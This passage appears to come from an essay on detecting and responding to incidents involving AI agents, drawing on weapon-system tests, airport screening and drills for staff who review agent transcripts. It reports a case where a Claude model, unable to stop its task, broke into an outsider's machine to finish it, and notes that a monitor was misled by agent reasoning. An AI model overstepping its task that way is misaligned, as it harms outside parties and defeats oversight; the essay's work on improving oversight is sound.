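In one case GAO reported, an assessment had found 20 vulnerabilities in a weapon system, but only one had been corrected when a later test team arrived. The team used the others to take control. Officials said they had worked out a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place. Another team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had found.

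Earlier tests of these programmes produced correct findings. The office responsible for the system knew how it could fail, but it seems not to have known that the contractor hadn't made the repairs. It could have learned this by asking for a retest. Testing earlier would have helped only if someone had also checked the repairs. The case concerns a single system, so it doesn't show that one in 20 is a typical repair rate, but it's a good reason to doubt that earlier testing is enough.

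The January incident with Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer case of nobody responding. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally disabled its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried eight times to end the task and failed, so it looked for other ways to finish and broke into someone else's machine.

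A working stop command, or one person watching, might have prevented this. At the time, Anthropic monitored some of its high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Nobody was responsible for responding if a model tried to stop overnight. Staffing is therefore part of the explanation, although a working stop command would have been much cheaper than a night shift.

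UK AISI responded much better. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. Staff also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The people who got the alert evidently had the authority to do this, or could quickly reach someone who did.

Operators may also need to notify outsiders affected by an incident. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday, but it still hadn't reached one of them when it published its account that Thursday. It has since notified everyone affected. A company that lets AI agents attack test targets could decide in advance who will tell an outside organisation that an agent has broken into its database, and how to find the right contact on a weekend.

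### Rehearsing an incident

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident meet, and a moderator describes one to them step by step. At each step they say what they would do, but they don't touch a live system.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran its first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and a second that September. Participants worked through an imagined incident involving an AI system and discussed how they would share information about it. CISA used what it learned in a playbook for reporting AI incidents, published in January 2025.

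The retailer could run a smaller version in an hour. The moderator announces that it's Sunday and refunds have tripled. The support employee says she would call the engineer on duty, and the moderator replies that the engineer isn't answering. If she has no second number to call, the retailer has found a gap. The chatbot's supplier should also take part, since the Claude incidents happened at the boundary between two companies' responsibilities. The moderator can ask who is checking that the old payment account is closed, and see whether each company says it's the other's job.

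A tabletop exercise can't measure how often operators detect attacks, though, because the moderator starts by telling them there is an incident. The weapon operators who thought crashes were normal might have done very well in one.

The retailer needs an unannounced drill to find out whether staff notice. It could make a copy of the chatbot pay false refunds to invented customers and send the alerts to the real duty phone. The organisers then record how long the employee takes to notice, to reach someone who can act, and to switch refunds off. If she hasn't noticed after two hours, they tell her, as the weapons testers did, and time the remaining steps.

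Drills on live systems can cause damage. One of the Pentagon's tests had to stop for safety reasons after the team only scanned the system, a basic step that most attackers would take. This is why it matters to use the copy and to have someone who knows about the drill and can step in before anyone calls the police or shuts down the real shop. Evaluators who work inside an AI developer could run such drills, since Charnock and colleagues already want them to check whether staff escalate and review alerts properly.

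### Planting errors for staff to find

Airport screeners look for something rare, and airports test them with software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags have a false picture in them. After she marks or misses one, a message appears on the screen saying it was a test. The airport gets a running record of how often each screener detects a threat, without anyone having to smuggle a weapon into the building.

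Planted pictures give screeners something to find when real targets are rare, because people who almost never find a target seem to get worse at finding them. In a study that Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers who weren't professional screeners searched cluttered pictures for a target. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

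Governments generally keep airport detection rates secret, but in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of about 4%. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and passenger searches, so the figure doesn't measure how well screeners read X-ray images. It does suggest that an airport shouldn't rely on planted pictures alone to test its security.

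A company whose staff review the work of AI agents could add a few known bad transcripts to their queue. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. A reviewer who sees two planted transcripts a week would need almost two years to get through 200, so a small team would do better to pool its results and judge the review process instead of individual reviewers.

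The company should also plant harmless transcripts that look alarming, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

The airport method doesn't transfer completely to reviewing AI agents. A bag either contains a gun or it doesn't, but reviewers may disagree about whether an agent has overstepped its task. The evidence may also be spread over a day's work instead of appearing in one image. And an agent's transcript, unlike an X-ray image, may contain pages of reasoning about why what it shows is harmless. Anthropic's automated monitor did far worse when it could read the reasoning. A company could test whether its staff have the same weakness by giving half of them the planted transcripts with the reasoning and the other half the same transcripts without it.

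Realistic examples are hard to invent, but the incidents of 2026 have provided some. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it. Reviewers who follow the news might recognise it, so a company using it as a test would first have to change the names and details.
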